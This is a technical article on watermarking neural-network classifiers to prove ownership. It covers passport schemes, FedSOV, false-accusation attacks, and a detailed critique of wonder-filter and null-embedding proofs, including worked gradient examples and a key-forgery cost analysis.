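The main response has been to restrict which keys are valid. Trapdoor normalisation requires the signs to encode a hash of the passport instead of a message the owner chooses, so a slight change to the passport changes about half of the required signs.

Xu, Cui and Chang (2025), in *CHIP*, tested this against a strong attacker who has the genuine passport and 30% of the training data. Without changing the model, the attacker looks for a very different passport that yields the same signs. The attack worked on all five schemes they tested, with little loss of accuracy on the four older ones. But where the rules required the signs to match a hash of the passport, the forged passport's hash matched only about 50% of them, no better than chance.

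The attacker can also pick a passport first, compute its hash, and then train part of the passport layer until the signs match. Cui and colleagues gave their attacker 10% of the training data and both versions of the model, with and without passport layers. The table shows accuracy first with the genuine passport, then with the forged one. The last row is Cui and colleagues' own design, which hashes the passport and ties it more closely to the layer's output.

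| Scheme | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | AlexNet, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, no hash | 94.1% → 94.4% | 62.9% → 64.1% | 90.8% → 85.7% | 51.8% → 52.0% |
| Trapdoor normalisation | 94.7% → 94.2% | 75.6% → 66.7% | 91.0% → 53.2% | 68.1% → 1.7% |
| Cui and colleagues | 94.9% → 92.9% | 76.1% → 50.3% | 91.4% → 16.1% | 67.9% → 1.0% |

The hashed designs hold up well on AlexNet, but on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10 they hardly hinder Bob, who matches every sign and loses at most two points. Cui and colleagues would still reject his claim, because they also require the versions with and without the passport to differ by less than 0.05 points, and his differ by 1.8. The defence therefore depends on a very strict tolerance, and if Bob knows about it, he could train for a smaller gap.

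A hash therefore forces Bob to generate his key first and then change part of the model to match it, which makes his attack a form of piracy. The hash doesn't stop him if he can retrain the model to fit that key without losing accuracy. Preventing retraining isn't enough on its own either, because without the hash he can choose a key that fits the existing model.

### FedSOV: tying the key to a person

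A hash of a picture still doesn't identify anyone. *FedSOV* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2023) ties the watermark to people with digital signatures. Each person signs messages with a private key that only they can use, and anyone can check the signatures with that person's public key. It is designed for federated learning, in which many participants (clients) train one model together without sharing their data, and any of them may later need to prove part-ownership.

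1. Each client generates a pair of keys and sends the public one to the server.
2. The server joins all the public keys end to end and hashes the result into a mark of fixed length, h = H(pk₁‖pk₂‖…‖pk_K). Its length stays the same however many clients there are.
3. The clients train the mark into the scales of the normalisation layers. As in Uchida and colleagues' method, a verifier reads the bits from the signs of the weights multiplied by a matrix.
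4. In a dispute, the verifier compares the bits in the model with the hash of the public keys, and a client proves ownership by signing with the matching private key.

Bob can't use a client's public key as his own, because he can't sign with it. He also can't find a key pair of his own whose hash fits the model by searching for one. Yang and colleagues calculate that ownership remains secure even if only 82.1% of a 2,048-bit mark is still readable. The chance of an unrelated hash matching the model that closely is less than 1 in 10¹⁹⁰.

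FedSOV makes the matrix and the position of the mark public standards, the same for everyone. If Bob could choose the matrix, he could adjust it until it extracted the hash of his own public key from the weights, and the signature would be of little use.

This also rules out a dispute in which both sides pass verification. The model holds only one string of bits at the standard position. Two unrelated marks differ in about half their bits, and a claim passes only if at most 17.9% of its bits are wrong, so no string can satisfy both. Bob can still attempt a takeover by training the hash of his own public key over the clients' mark. Yang and colleagues assume that he can't damage much of the mark without harming the model's accuracy. This assumption may be optimistic, because writing a second message over Uchida and colleagues' mark left the first one full of errors.

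### Keys prepared before the model exists

A trustworthy date can serve the same purpose as the hash, as it can for backdoor marks. In Riaño and colleagues' scheme, the owner timestamps a commitment to the key, the owner's identity and the exact model file before release. *From Bits to Beliefs* likewise requires the owner to register a hash that fixes the meaning of every answer before the disputed model is deployed.

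Checking dates does not stop the false accuser whom Liu and colleagues describe, because his key is older than the model he attacks. He trains his own model on similar data, assigns wrong labels to some pictures, alters the pictures until his model gives those labels, and registers everything. Pictures altered to fool one model, called adversarial examples, often fool others trained for the same task. When an innocent developer later releases such a model, it therefore tends to give the registered labels too. In realistic configurations, the attack worked against all five schemes they tested, on CIFAR-10, the larger ImageNet, and Amazon's commercial image-recognition service, Rekognition.

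Two of those five schemes were fingerprints, which identify a model by traits it already has. *FIT-Print* (2025) also attacks fingerprints and finds that one of the simplest ways to make adversarial examples is enough to claim some independent models. *SWAP* (2025) describes the same threat for soft prompts, the learned inputs that adapt the image-and-text model CLIP to a task.

Hashing only part of the key does not solve this. In DAWN, the owner computes each false label from a secret key and the picture, so an accuser can't choose the labels that suit him. But the calculation is designed to ignore small changes to the picture, because otherwise a thief could spot the false answers by sending near-identical queries. Liu and colleagues exploited this tolerance by computing the label first and then altering the picture until their model output that label. The computed label stayed the same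 for more than 88% of the altered pictures.

The same trick could work against any scheme that fixes a pattern by hash but lets the claimant supply the images it is applied to. Null embedding computes its pattern from the owner's signature, so the judge should choose the test images.

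## Wonder filters: the 2019 claim that a second watermark is impossible

In *Persistent and Unforgeable Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Li, Willson and colleagues introduced the wonder filter, a watermark design that includes null embedding. Null embedding trains a model to give the correct label even when a chosen block of pixels holds values far outside the normal range. Li and colleagues offered a proof that nobody can add a second watermark of this kind to a finished model. The proof depends on the training loss becoming undefined when the model assigns zero probability to the correct label. Whether it does depends on how the training program calculates the loss, and an attacker can choose the program. In their 2020 revision, Li and colleagues argued instead that adding a second watermark destroys the model's normal accuracy.

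### A block of extreme pixels

A wonder filter overwrites a 6×6 block of an image. It sets each of the 36 pixels to +2000 or −2000, according to a bit pattern that the owner computes from a digital signature. Ordinary pixel values run from 0 to 255, or from 0 to 1 after scaling, but the model can process any number.

The owner trains the model from the start on ordinary images and two kinds of marked ones. For the true embedding, images with the pattern all get one fixed label. For the null embedding, images with the inverted pattern, in which +2000 and −2000 are swapped, keep their correct labels. (The 2020 revision swaps the two patterns, which doesn't affect the argument here.) A judge accepts the watermark if the scores on the two embeddings are both above 80%.

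The marked digit model classified 98.63% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 99.24% for an unmarked one. It gave the fixed label to every image with the pattern, and the correct label to 99.59% of those with the inverted pattern.

### The proof of Theorem 2

Theorem 2 states that once a model contains one wonder filter, it is impossible to add the null embedding of a different one. The argument concerns the last stage of the network, where each class has a raw score z. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

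q_j = exp(z_j) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

Suppose Bob wants to add his own null embedding to a traffic-sign model:

1. He puts his pattern of ±2000 on a picture of a stop sign and keeps the correct label. The model has never seen this pattern, and the huge inputs produce huge scores.
2. One score is far above the rest, say the one for "speed limit". Softmax gives that class a probability of 1 and every other class a probability of 0.
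3. The loss includes the logarithm of the probability for "stop sign". That probability is 0, and log(0) is undefined.
4. Without a defined loss, the training program can't work out which way to move the weights, so it doesn't update them.

Li and colleagues worked through the third step in a talk in October 2019, using a loss that adds up a term for every class:

ℓ = −Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

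Here yᵢ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and pᵢ is the model's probability for class i. In Bob's case, log(0) appears twice, because "stop sign" has a probability of 0 and "speed limit" a probability of 1. The usual cross-entropy loss, −log q, has only the "stop sign" term, but the result is the same.

Some of Bob's pictures will show actual speed-limit signs. The model already labels those correctly with complete confidence, so their loss is zero and training on them doesn't change the model. If the proof is right, none of his marked images can change it either.

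The talk also gives another explanation, that a new null embedding "breaks" normal classification because it changes the input space the model has learned to use. The two explanations predict different results, because the log(0) argument requires the weights to stay the same, and normal accuracy can't fall unless they change. The survey *Deep Learning Backdoors* repeats the conclusion that null embedding "locks down" the model against further watermarks, without choosing between the explanations.

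### A confident mistake still moves the weights

The zero comes from rounding. The softmax formula itself always gives a positive probability, because exp(z) is positive for every finite z, but a program that stores numbers in 32 bits rounds a class's probability to zero once the class's score is more than about 104 below the highest score.

This is a familiar problem in machine learning. The textbook chapter Dive into Deep Learning's *Concise Implementation of Softmax Regression* warns that the rounded probability leads to log(0) and then to undefined results during training. The remedy is to combine the softmax and the logarithm in one formula, so that the program never has to take the logarithm of a rounded probability. For correct class y, the loss becomes:

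L = log(Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)) − z_y

If the winning score is 400 and the correct class scores 200, the loss is 200, which is very high but finite.

Training depends on the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in each score. *Accurately Computing the Softmax Function* points out that softmax is the gradient of the first term in this formula. The second term subtracts 1 for the correct class and nothing for the others, so:

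∂L/∂z_j = q_j − y_j

The gradient at the output is the prediction minus the target. For a completely confident mistake, it is +1 for the class the model chose and −1 for the correct class, the largest magnitudes possible. The model therefore gets the strongest correction in the case where Theorem 2 requires no correction.

The correction then passes back through the layers. For a weight in the first layer, the gradient is the error signal multiplied by the input, which is a pixel value. With the same error signal, a pixel of 2000 produces a gradient 4,000 times as large as a pixel of 0.5. More generally, Lin explains in a university lecture that multiplying the inputs by 1,000 multiplies the gradients by 1,000, and that the model might not learn unless the learning rate is lowered.

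### A worked example of one training step

The following example is an illustration, not one of Li and colleagues' experiments. Its numbers are invented, except for the learning rate of 0.001, which they listed in 2020 for their digit models.

In a simplified example, a classifier has two classes, A and B. One pixel adds 0.2 times its value to the score for A and 0.1 times its value to the score for B. Bob sets this pixel to 2000 and labels the image B. The rest of the image adds nothing to either score.

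1. The score is 400 for A and 200 for B. The probability of B is e⁻²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁸⁷, which a 32-bit program rounds to zero.
2. The loss calculated from the raw scores is 200. The gradient at the output is +1 for A and −1 for B.
3. Multiplied by the pixel value, this gives a gradient of 2000 for A's weight and −2000 for B's.
4. Each weight moves against its gradient by 0.001 × 2000 = 2. A's weight falls from 0.2 to −1.8, and B's rises from 0.1 to 2.1.
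5. The same image now scores −3,600 for A and 4,200 for B, so the model is certain that it is B.

One step was enough to embed Bob's label, but the step was far too large. Suppose an ordinary image of A has a value of 0.5 at this pixel, and the rest of the image favours A by 1.5. Before the step, A led by 1.55 and had a probability of 82%. After it, B leads by 0.45 and A's probability is 39%, so the model now misclassifies the image.

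Bob can avoid this by lowering the learning rate to 0.000001. Each step then reduces A's lead on the marked image by 8, and after 25 steps the lead is gone. Both weights are now 0.15, and the model still gives the ordinary image of A a probability of 82%.

Bob has much less freedom with a real image classifier. It applies the same filters across the whole image, so the weights that respond to his block also process everything else. Part of the error signal may also be lost, because units pass none of it back while they are switched off. The example refutes the claim that log(0) stops the weights from moving, but adding a working watermark to a real model is much harder than changing two weights.

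### Why the choice of software matters

The same confident mistake has three different effects, depending on how the program calculates the loss. The table applies each method to Bob's image in the example.

| Calculation | Loss | Gradient at the output | Effect on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the raw scores | 200 | +1 and −1 | a very large step |
| From probabilities, with a lower limit of 10⁻⁷ | 16.1 | 0 | none from this image |
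| From probabilities, with no limit | infinite | undefined | undefined, unless the program skips the update |

The middle row, which comes close to Theorem 2, describes Keras, a widely used library for training neural networks. By default, TensorFlow's *tf.keras.losses.categorical_crossentropy* expects probabilities instead of raw scores. The source code quoted in *how is the categorical crossentropy implemented in keras* raises any probability below a small limit to that limit before taking the logarithm. Keras sets this limit to 10⁻⁷ by default.

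This prevents log(0), but it also makes the loss 16.1 whether the correct class has a probability of 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻⁸⁷. A small change to the weights therefore doesn't change the loss, so the gradient is zero and gives no signal to correct the mistake. This happens once the correct class's logit trails the highest logit by about 16, far less than the gap of 104 needed for the probability to round to zero.

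Even so, this differs slightly from what the proof describes, because only the marked images stop contributing. The ordinary images in the same batch still produce useful gradients, and the program updates the weights to fit them.

With no limit, the result is usually worse for Bob than a frozen model. The program subtracts an undefined number from each weight, which makes the weight undefined too, and the model stops working. The weights stay unchanged only if the program detects the problem and skips the update.

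Bob can avoid both outcomes by calculating the loss from the raw scores, which requires no special expertise. A copy of TensorFlow's beginner example for recognising digits, hosted by Florida State University, does this and includes a comment that the direct formula can be numerically unstable.

Another difficulty with the proof is that none of its four steps depends on the model having been trained. A new network, with its random starting weights, also turns inputs of 2000 into large scores, so it can be completely confident and wrong. If log(0) stopped all learning from such images, it could stop the owner from embedding the first watermark. Since owners can embed one, the difference between an owner and a pirate must come from something else, such as what the model has already learned.

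### Searching for the owner's pattern

Theorem 3 makes a similar claim about an attacker who wants to discover the owner's pattern. It states that no method based on the loss or its gradient can make the search cheaper, so the attacker has to guess at random. Theorem 4 then gives the chance that one guess is right:

P = 1 / (m · Y · 2^(n²)), with m = (height − n + 1)(width − n + 1)

Here n is the block's side length in pixels, m is the number of possible positions for the block, and Y is the number of classes. A digit image is 28 pixels square, so a 6×6 block has 529 possible positions. With ten labels and 2³⁶ patterns, the chance is 2.75 × 10⁻¹⁵. For faces, it is 5.40 × 10⁻¹⁸.

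Blind guessing is impractical, because trying every position and pattern on the digit model would take about 1.2 million years at one second per check. The talk gives 69 million years for the same rate, but that figure corresponds to one minute per check.

Theorem 3 is less well supported, because Bob has the weights and can read the raw scores. These scores can keep changing with the pixel values even when the probabilities have rounded to 0 and 1. If a pattern with 30 of the 36 signs correct already raised the score for the owner's label, Bob could improve his guess a few pixels at a time. The search might still fail, because it could lead to some other pattern that produces the same label. But that would depend on the model, and Li and colleagues would have to show it by experiment.

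### Piracy tests in which almost nothing changed

Li and colleagues did test the design, and the results in the talk closely resemble Theorem 2. They tried for 100 epochs to train a second watermark into a marked model. The model did not learn the attacker's mark, and the accuracy of the owner's mark stayed high.

They also tried an attack in which Bob already knows the owner's pattern and retrains the model for 100 epochs to connect that pattern with a different label. The table compares the scores reported for the marked models with the scores after this attack.

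| Task | Normal accuracy | Owner's true embedding | Owner's null embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 98.63% → 98.68% | 100% → 100% | 99.59% → 99.58% |
| Traffic signs | 94.9% → 94.87% | 100% → 100% | 99.48% → 99.43% |
| Faces | 98.74% → 98.32% | 100% → 100% | 99.48% → 99.24% |

This resistance seems strong at first. After Bob trains the model for 100 epochs to give the pattern a new label, it still gives the old one every time. With the older backdoor designs, ten epochs or fewer were enough to add a second mark.

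However, a training program that ignored Bob's marked images would produce the same figures. The small changes in accuracy even fit this explanation better than they fit the proof. If no weights had moved, the model would have scored exactly the same on the same test images. One would expect small shifts if the ordinary images were still training the model while the marked ones contributed nothing. A loss with a lower limit on the probabilities would have that effect. The figures are consistent with such a loss, but they don't establish that Li and colleagues used one.

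The 2019 figures don't show whether the model resisted the pirate watermark or the attack never really began to train it in. A better test would repeat the attack with the loss calculated from the raw scores, and check that the marked images produce gradients. If the model still didn't learn the pirate watermark, the resistance would have to come from the model itself.

The 2020 revision gives more reason to doubt that the model was frozen. It uses the same extreme value of 2000, but in its experiments pirate training wrecks normal accuracy, which is impossible unless the weights change. Li and colleagues also now acknowledge that someone who learns the owner's pattern could corrupt the mark with a little training. That reverses the 2019 finding that even a known pattern was safe from relabelling.

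### Raising the pixel values gradually

If the problem is the sudden jump to pixel values of 2000, Bob could start with values of 1 and raise them gradually as the model learns his pattern. He would have to watch the size of his training steps.

In the two-class example, let v be the value of Bob's pixel. Each weight's gradient and its effect on the scores are both proportional to v, so one step changes the difference between the two scores by at most 2 × 0.001 × v². This limit is 0.002 when v is 1, 20 when v is 100, and 8,000 when v is 2,000. If Bob keeps the same learning rate as v increases, the later steps could wreck the model even if there were a less damaging way to add a second watermark.

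Bob would therefore need to lower the learning rate as the pixel values rise. In 2020 Li and colleagues tried very low rates on digit recognition, with the extreme value at 2000. The model kept most of its normal accuracy but still did not learn the pirate watermark, so step size alone doesn't seem to explain the resistance, at least on that task. The test doesn't show what would happen if Bob raised the values and lowered the rate together.

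Bob could also use a pattern with low values, around 1, similar to the stamped patterns of older backdoor watermarks. Theorem 2 doesn't protect against this, because its proof relies on extreme inputs. The protection comes from the assumption that Bob must use the owner's public procedure, which fixes the extreme value at 2000, so a pattern with low values doesn't count as a watermark. The judge has to enforce that rule. If the judge accepts evidence from any watermarking scheme, Bob can try to train an ordinary backdoor into the model and use it to claim ownership.

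## Null embedding: tying accuracy to a key pattern

In the 2020 version of the design, Li and colleagues keep the wonder filter's block of extreme pixels but rely on the loss of normal accuracy, instead of a proof, to prevent a second watermark. The pattern comes from the owner's digital signature, so Alice can show that it is hers and Bob can't just pick one that suits her model. Images allow hundreds of trillions of patterns, but the motion-sensor data they also tested allows only about 240,000, so Bob could expect to find a signature that passes in about two days without training anything.

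### From a signature to a pattern

Alice doesn't draw her pattern. She computes it in steps that a judge can repeat:

1. She joins her name and a timestamp into one string, v.
2. She signs v with her private key, which gives the signature sig.
3. She puts the signature through four hash functions, h₁ to h₄, which give four very large, unpredictable numbers.
4. She reduces these numbers to a label, a set of bits and a position.

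The last step uses remainders. The expression "a mod b" means the remainder after dividing a by b, so a number mod 10 is just its last digit. For a model with Y classes, inputs of height H and width W, and a block n pixels on each side:

- fixed label: y_W = h₁(sig) mod Y
- pattern bits: h₂(sig) mod 2^(n²)
- top row of the block: h₃(sig) mod (H − n + 1)
- left column of the block: h₄(sig) mod (W − n + 1)

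Li and colleagues print the last two without the "+ 1". That version would never use the last possible row or column, and it would divide by zero for an input exactly as wide as the block. The extreme value λ is always 2000.

The four hash functions have to differ. If h₃ and h₄ were the same, the block's row and column would be equal on every square image, so the block could only lie along the diagonal.

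The signature links the pattern to Alice and keeps it secret. If she hashed only her name and the date, anyone who guessed them could compute her pattern and train the model to forget it. Altınay, İşler and Erkin, in *Extending Null Embedding for Deep Neural Network (DNN) Watermarking*, rebuilt the scheme with the hash function SHA-256 and a common type of RSA signature (PKCS#1 v1.5). This type always gives the same result for the same key and text, so Alice gets one pattern per timestamp. She can change the timestamp to get a new pattern for her next model, but she doesn't have to, because the signature covers only v and not the model.

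### One digit image, two embeddings

Suppose Alice is training a digit classifier on MNIST, whose images are 28 pixels square, and her signature gives the fixed label 3. It also puts a 6×6 block in rows 5 to 10 and columns 16 to 21, and the first six of its 36 bits are 101100. A 1 means +2000 and a 0 means −2000. One training image shows a 7. Alice uses it in three versions:

| Version | First row of the block | Label to learn |
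|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | ordinary values from 0 to 1 | 7 |
| With the pattern p | +2000, −2000, +2000, +2000, −2000, −2000 | 7 |
| With the inverted pattern | −2000, +2000, −2000, −2000, +2000, +2000 | 3 |

The other 748 pixels are the same in all three images. The model must use those pixels alone to classify the image as a 7 when p is present, but it must output 3 when the inverted pattern is present, just as it must for a 1 or an 8 with that pattern.

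In Li and colleagues' notation, F(x) is the model's label for image x, y is the correct label, and x ⊕ [p, λ] is the image with the pattern written into it. The two conditions are:

- null embedding: F(x ⊕ [p, λ]) = F(x) = y
- true embedding: F(x ⊕ [inv(p), λ]) = y_W, where y_W ≠ y

The definitions require this for every input, which no real classifier achieves, so the judge applies a threshold instead. The condition y_W ≠ y also excludes images that show a 3. A model with no watermark could label those images as 3, so that label is not evidence of a true embedding.

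Alice trains on all three versions from the first epoch by minimising a loss with three terms:

L = ℓ(x, y) + α·ℓ(x ⊕ [inv(p), λ], y_W) + β·ℓ(x ⊕ [p, λ], y)

Here ℓ is an ordinary classification loss such as cross-entropy. α and β, which Li and colleagues call injection rates, weight the true and null embeddings. Alice can control them by choosing how many marked copies to add to the training data.

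For example, partway through training the model might give the label 7 a probability of 0.9 for the unmarked image and 0.5 when p is present, and give the label 3 a probability of 0.2 when the inverted pattern is present. The three losses are then 0.11, 0.69 and 1.61. If α and β are both 0.5, the total is 0.11 + 0.35 + 0.80 = 1.26. Most of this comes from the marked versions, so the model can't reach a low loss only by learning to classify unmarked digits.

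### Why one pattern constrains the whole model

Li and colleagues explain the effect by describing training as a search across a landscape, where each point is one setting of the model's weights and its height is the loss. Ordinary training can end at any low point. Null embedding adds a penalty wherever the pattern changes the model's answer, which confines the search to points where the pattern leaves the answer unchanged.

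If the block is small, they expect this region to be large and varied enough to contain accurate models. They found that the block could cover up to 10% of the input before normal accuracy dropped noticeably, and Alice's block covers 4.6% of a digit image. They also expect a different pattern to confine training to a different region. A pirate who tried to move a finished model from one region to the other would then have to change it into a model that no longer classifies well along the way. They tested both hypotheses by experiment but did not prove either.

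A single unit of a network shows how the two embeddings can coexist, and why the null embedding is the more demanding one. (This is an illustration, not Li and colleagues' own argument.) Many units add up their weighted inputs, pass the total on if it is positive and output zero otherwise. Suppose a unit receives two of the block's pixels, with weights of −0.1 and 0.1, and p sets those pixels to +2000 and −2000:

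- With p, the total is −200 − 200 = −400, so the unit outputs 0.
- With the inverted pattern, the total is +400, and the unit passes it on. Later layers can turn such a large number into a high score for the label 3.
- On an unmarked image, the two pixels add at most 0.1.

One unit like this might be enough for the true embedding, but the null embedding requires every unit that receives the block's pixels to output something harmless when p is present. If one unit passes on 400 where later layers normally receive about 1, that value can outweigh the rest of the image.

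The first layers of an image classifier apply the same small filters at every position, so the filters that process the block also have to detect edges and curves in the rest of the image. A 3×3 filter can overlap a 6×6 block in 64 positions, each covering a different part of the pattern. The model therefore has to learn filters that describe ordinary images well without producing disruptive outputs across the block.

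This would also explain why a second pattern causes so much damage. Alice never trained her filters on Bob's pattern, so some of them are likely to produce huge numbers when it appears. If Bob changes those filters to suit his pattern, he also changes how the model processes ordinary images. On the digit model, the first few updates of such an attack cut normal accuracy from 99% to about 10%, the same as random guessing.

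Some settings of the weights satisfy both Alice's pattern and Bob's, though. Li and colleagues found that an owner can put several independently generated watermarks into one model without losing accuracy, as long as the owner adds them all during the original training. The protection therefore depends on how hard it is to reach such a setting from a finished model, which only experiments can measure.

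### Why the design adds a true embedding

Li and colleagues first considered null embedding alone, but found that it caused some false positives during verification. They suggest that some parts of an input naturally have little influence on the label, so an unmarked model may give the right answer whatever those pixels contain. The problem was severe in Altınay and colleagues' experiments, where unmarked digit models scored 95% on the null check.

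A true embedding alone would have a different weakness. Extreme pixels can make an unmarked model assign the same label to almost every image. With ten classes, there is roughly a one in ten chance that this is the label Alice's signature gives.

An accidental pass is much less likely when the judge requires both the null and true checks. The same 36 pixels must have no effect on the label with one set of signs and determine it completely with the signs reversed. A block fails the true check if the model always ignores it, and the null check if it always overrides the rest of the input. Because the true embedding uses the inverted pattern, one signature determines both tests, and they never require different labels for the same input.

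Li and colleagues measured how often a random pattern passes by accident. They tried 1,000 random patterns on unmarked models for each of their six tasks, and none passed, so the accidental pass rate for a task is probably below 0.3%. This is good evidence for a judge who tests one key that Alice fixed in advance.

### What the judge checks

Alice gives a trusted judge her signature, her public key and the string v. The judge then:

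1. Uses the public key to check that the signature is a valid signature on v, and rejects the claim if it isn't.
2. Repeats the hash calculation to get the pattern and the fixed label.
3. Chooses a set of test images and makes two marked copies of each, one with p and one with inv(p).
4. Measures the null score, which is the share of images that the model labels correctly both with and without p.
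5. Measures the true score, which is the share of images that get the fixed label when inv(p) is present.
6. Accepts the claim if the lower of the two scores is above 80%.

The judge only needs to query the model, provided the model accepts pixel values of 2000. Choosing the test images also blocks the trick that Liu and colleagues used against DAWN.

The threshold is 80%, but Li and colleagues report in an earlier 2020 draft that any value between 50% and 80% gave the same verdicts. The null score can never be higher than normal accuracy, because an image counts only if the model also labels its unmarked version correctly. A CIFAR-10 model with a normal accuracy of 85.6% can therefore exceed the threshold by at most 5.6 percentage points.

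If the judge uses too few images, a genuine owner may fail by chance. A model whose real null score is 85% would score 80% or less on about one in ten random sets of 100 images. A fixed threshold of 80% also can't work for tasks on which good models are less accurate than that. The unmarked AlexNet that Fan and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 classified only 68.3% of images correctly, so no owner of such a model could pass. The judge would need a lower threshold, or one set in proportion to normal accuracy.

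### What it costs the owner

Li and colleagues report that the watermark reduced normal accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87.6% to 85.6%. This is about 200 more mistakes on the 10,000 test images, an increase of one sixth. In their earlier draft, they reported a loss of 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points from a 6×6 block. The abstract-picture mark of Adi and colleagues did not reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10. A two-point loss may be acceptable for a photo-sorting service but not for a product that competes on accuracy. Because of this loss, Altınay and colleagues tried other pattern shapes.

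Training took up to 15% longer because the model has more examples to learn from, a modest increase if the owner plans for it. But null embedding works only during a model's original training, so an owner with a finished model has to retrain it from scratch, which could double the total cost. For the same reason, the owner can't give each customer a differently marked copy without training a separate model for each one. A shared mark can show who owns a leaked model, but not which customer leaked it.

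### How many patterns there are

Bob may be able to avoid training by signing strings of his own until one signature happens to give a pattern that passes verification on Alice's model. How long this takes depends on the number of possible combinations of position, bits and label. That number is 1/P, where P is the chance of a correct guess in Theorem 4 of the 2019 paper.

The table gives it for Li and colleagues' settings. The activity-task count and the attack based on it were derived from those settings and are not among their results.

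| Task | Input size | Block | Positions | Labels | Possible combinations | In bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | 80×3 | 3×3 | 78 | 6 | 240,000 | 18 |
| Digits | 28×28 | 6×6 | 529 | 10 | 3.6 × 10¹⁴ | 48 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32×32 | 6×6 | 729 | 10 | 5.0 × 10¹⁴ | 49 |
| Traffic signs | 48×48 | 6×6 | 1,849 | 43 | 5.5 × 10¹⁵ | 52 |
| Faces | 55×47 | 6×6 | 2,100 | 1,283 | 1.9 × 10¹⁷ | 57 |

In the activity task, the model uses 80 successive readings from a three-axis motion sensor to decide which of six activities, such as walking or jogging, a person is doing. Unlike in the other tasks, the input is only three values wide, so a square block can't be larger than 3×3. A block that size has nine values and can be filled in only 512 ways, compared with 69 billion for a 6×6 block.

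### Finding a signature that passes

Against the activity model, Bob could proceed as follows:

1. He writes a string with his own name and any timestamp, and signs it with his own private key.
2. He computes the pattern and label that this signature gives.
3. He runs the judge's test on his copy of Alice's model.
4. If the test fails, he changes the timestamp and tries again.

Each attempt has a 1 in 239,616 chance of giving exactly Alice's pattern and label. Li and colleagues report that one check on 1,000 activity samples takes 0.78 seconds. At that speed, Bob needs 52 hours on average and has an even chance of success within 36. He won't run out of timestamps, because three days contain more than 240,000 seconds.

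He can also split the search into two steps. First, he tests 78 × 512 = 39,936 blocks, which takes less than nine hours. He doesn't need to test the six labels separately because he can read the label from the model's outputs on an inverted pattern. Then he signs strings until one gives Alice's pattern and label, without running the model again. At an assumed 1,000 signatures a second, this takes about four minutes on average.

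The result is a counterfeit key with a valid signature. Resistance to pirate training doesn't prevent this, because the attack involves no such training. The judge would notice that both signatures lead to the same pattern and could reasonably conclude that one of the parties had searched for it, but couldn't tell which one. The timestamps don't help, because each claimant writes their own and the procedure doesn't check them. Bob can use dates from before Alice trained her model.

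Bob might succeed sooner if other patterns also pass. The tests with 1,000 random patterns can't rule this out, even for the image tasks. If one pattern in 10,000 passed by accident, a test of 1,000 would find none about nine times out of ten. Bob would find one after about 10,000 tries, which would take a little over two hours at 0.78 seconds each. The trillions of possible patterns wouldn't protect Alice then, because Bob wouldn't need to find hers.

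If only Alice's exact pattern passes, a search of the digit model would still take the 1.2 million years calculated for blind guessing.

### Why a strong hash does not prevent this

Bob signs with his own key and needs to match only the small part of the hash output that the pattern uses. He does not have to forge Alice's signature or reverse a strong one-way hash, which are the requirements that lead Li and colleagues to consider forgery infeasible.

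SHA-256 produces 256 bits. NIST's *Hash Functions*, a reference page from the US standards agency, also lists 256 bits as its strength against someone looking for an input that gives a chosen output, which means about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, far beyond any computer. But for the activity model, the watermark keeps only nine bits of one hash for the pattern, and the remainders that set the position and the label add about nine more. Two signatures that match in these roughly 18 bits give the same watermark, even if their hashes otherwise differ.

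Dang (2012) states in *Recommendation for Applications Using Approved Hash Algorithms* that shortening a hash to a certain number of bits reduces its resistance to this kind of search to that number of bits, whichever hash function produced it. A stronger function would therefore still leave Bob with 240,000 combinations to search.

For the digit model, the same rule gives about 48 bits. This matters if Bob has already learned Alice's pattern, because he can then search for a matching signature without checking each one against the model. At 1,000 signatures a second, matching her pattern and label would take one processor core about 11,500 years, but 10,000 cores could do it in a little over a year. That is far too expensive for a digit classifier, but matching a full 256-bit hash would be practically impossible.

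### Making the search longer

A larger block would help the activity model. An 8×3 block covers 24 of the 240 input values, or 10%, the share that Li and colleagues found harmless on image tasks. It can be placed in 73 positions and filled in about 17 million ways. Testing every combination would take one machine about 30 years, but a thousand machines could finish in 11 days. Scattering the 24 values across the input would give far more combinations, although scattered pixels verified poorly when Altınay and colleagues tried them on CIFAR-10.

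Another option is to derive three patterns from each signature and require all three to pass. Bob could still find Alice's patterns one at a time by testing the model, but he would need a single signature that gives three passing patterns. Finding one would take at least hundreds of trillions of attempts instead of 240,000. Three 3×3 blocks would cover up to 11% of the activity input, slightly above the tested limit, so the owner would need to check how they affect accuracy.

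A trustworthy registry would solve the problem more simply, as long as claimants had to register their signatures before Alice released her model and the judge counted how many each claimant had registered.

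## Null embedding under attack: what 500 attempts per task showed

In 2020, Li and colleagues tried to train 500 pirate watermarks into null-embedded models for each of six tasks. Most attacks ruined the model. Average normal accuracy fell from 86–98% to 11–36%, depending on the task. However, the spread of the scores shows that some attacks must have succeeded on at least two tasks, speech and traffic signs. Li and colleagues don't report attacking a trained model without a watermark, so their results don't show whether the owner's watermark causes the resistance.

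### Fifty pirate watermarks for each model

Five of the tasks are digits, faces, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and motion-sensor activity. In the sixth, the model has to recognise which of ten words a computer-generated recording contains. For each task, Li and colleagues trained ten watermarked models and attacked each one with 50 pirate watermarks. One attack runs like this:

1. Bob signs a string with his own key and computes his pattern and fixed label by the public procedure.
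2. He makes marked copies of his training samples for the null and true embeddings.
3. He fine-tunes Alice's model on the ordinary and marked samples for ten epochs.

Bob has 5,000 training samples for each image task and 2,000 for speech and activity. The table gives the average scores before and after the attack. The watermark scores are the lower of the null and true scores in each run.

| Task | Normal accuracy | Owner's watermark | Pirate watermark |
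|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 98.4% → 21.2% | 96.8% → 2.8% | 0.7% → 11.9% |
| Faces | 97.8% → 19.0% | 97.7% → 1.6% | 0.0% → 5.2% |
| Traffic signs | 96.1% → 11.2% | 95.9% → 6.8% | 0.2% → 7.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.6% → 24.4% | 84.1% → 6.8% | 1.1% → 13.5% |
| Speech | 97.9% → 34.5% | 97.7% → 10.3% | 0.9% → 27.8% |
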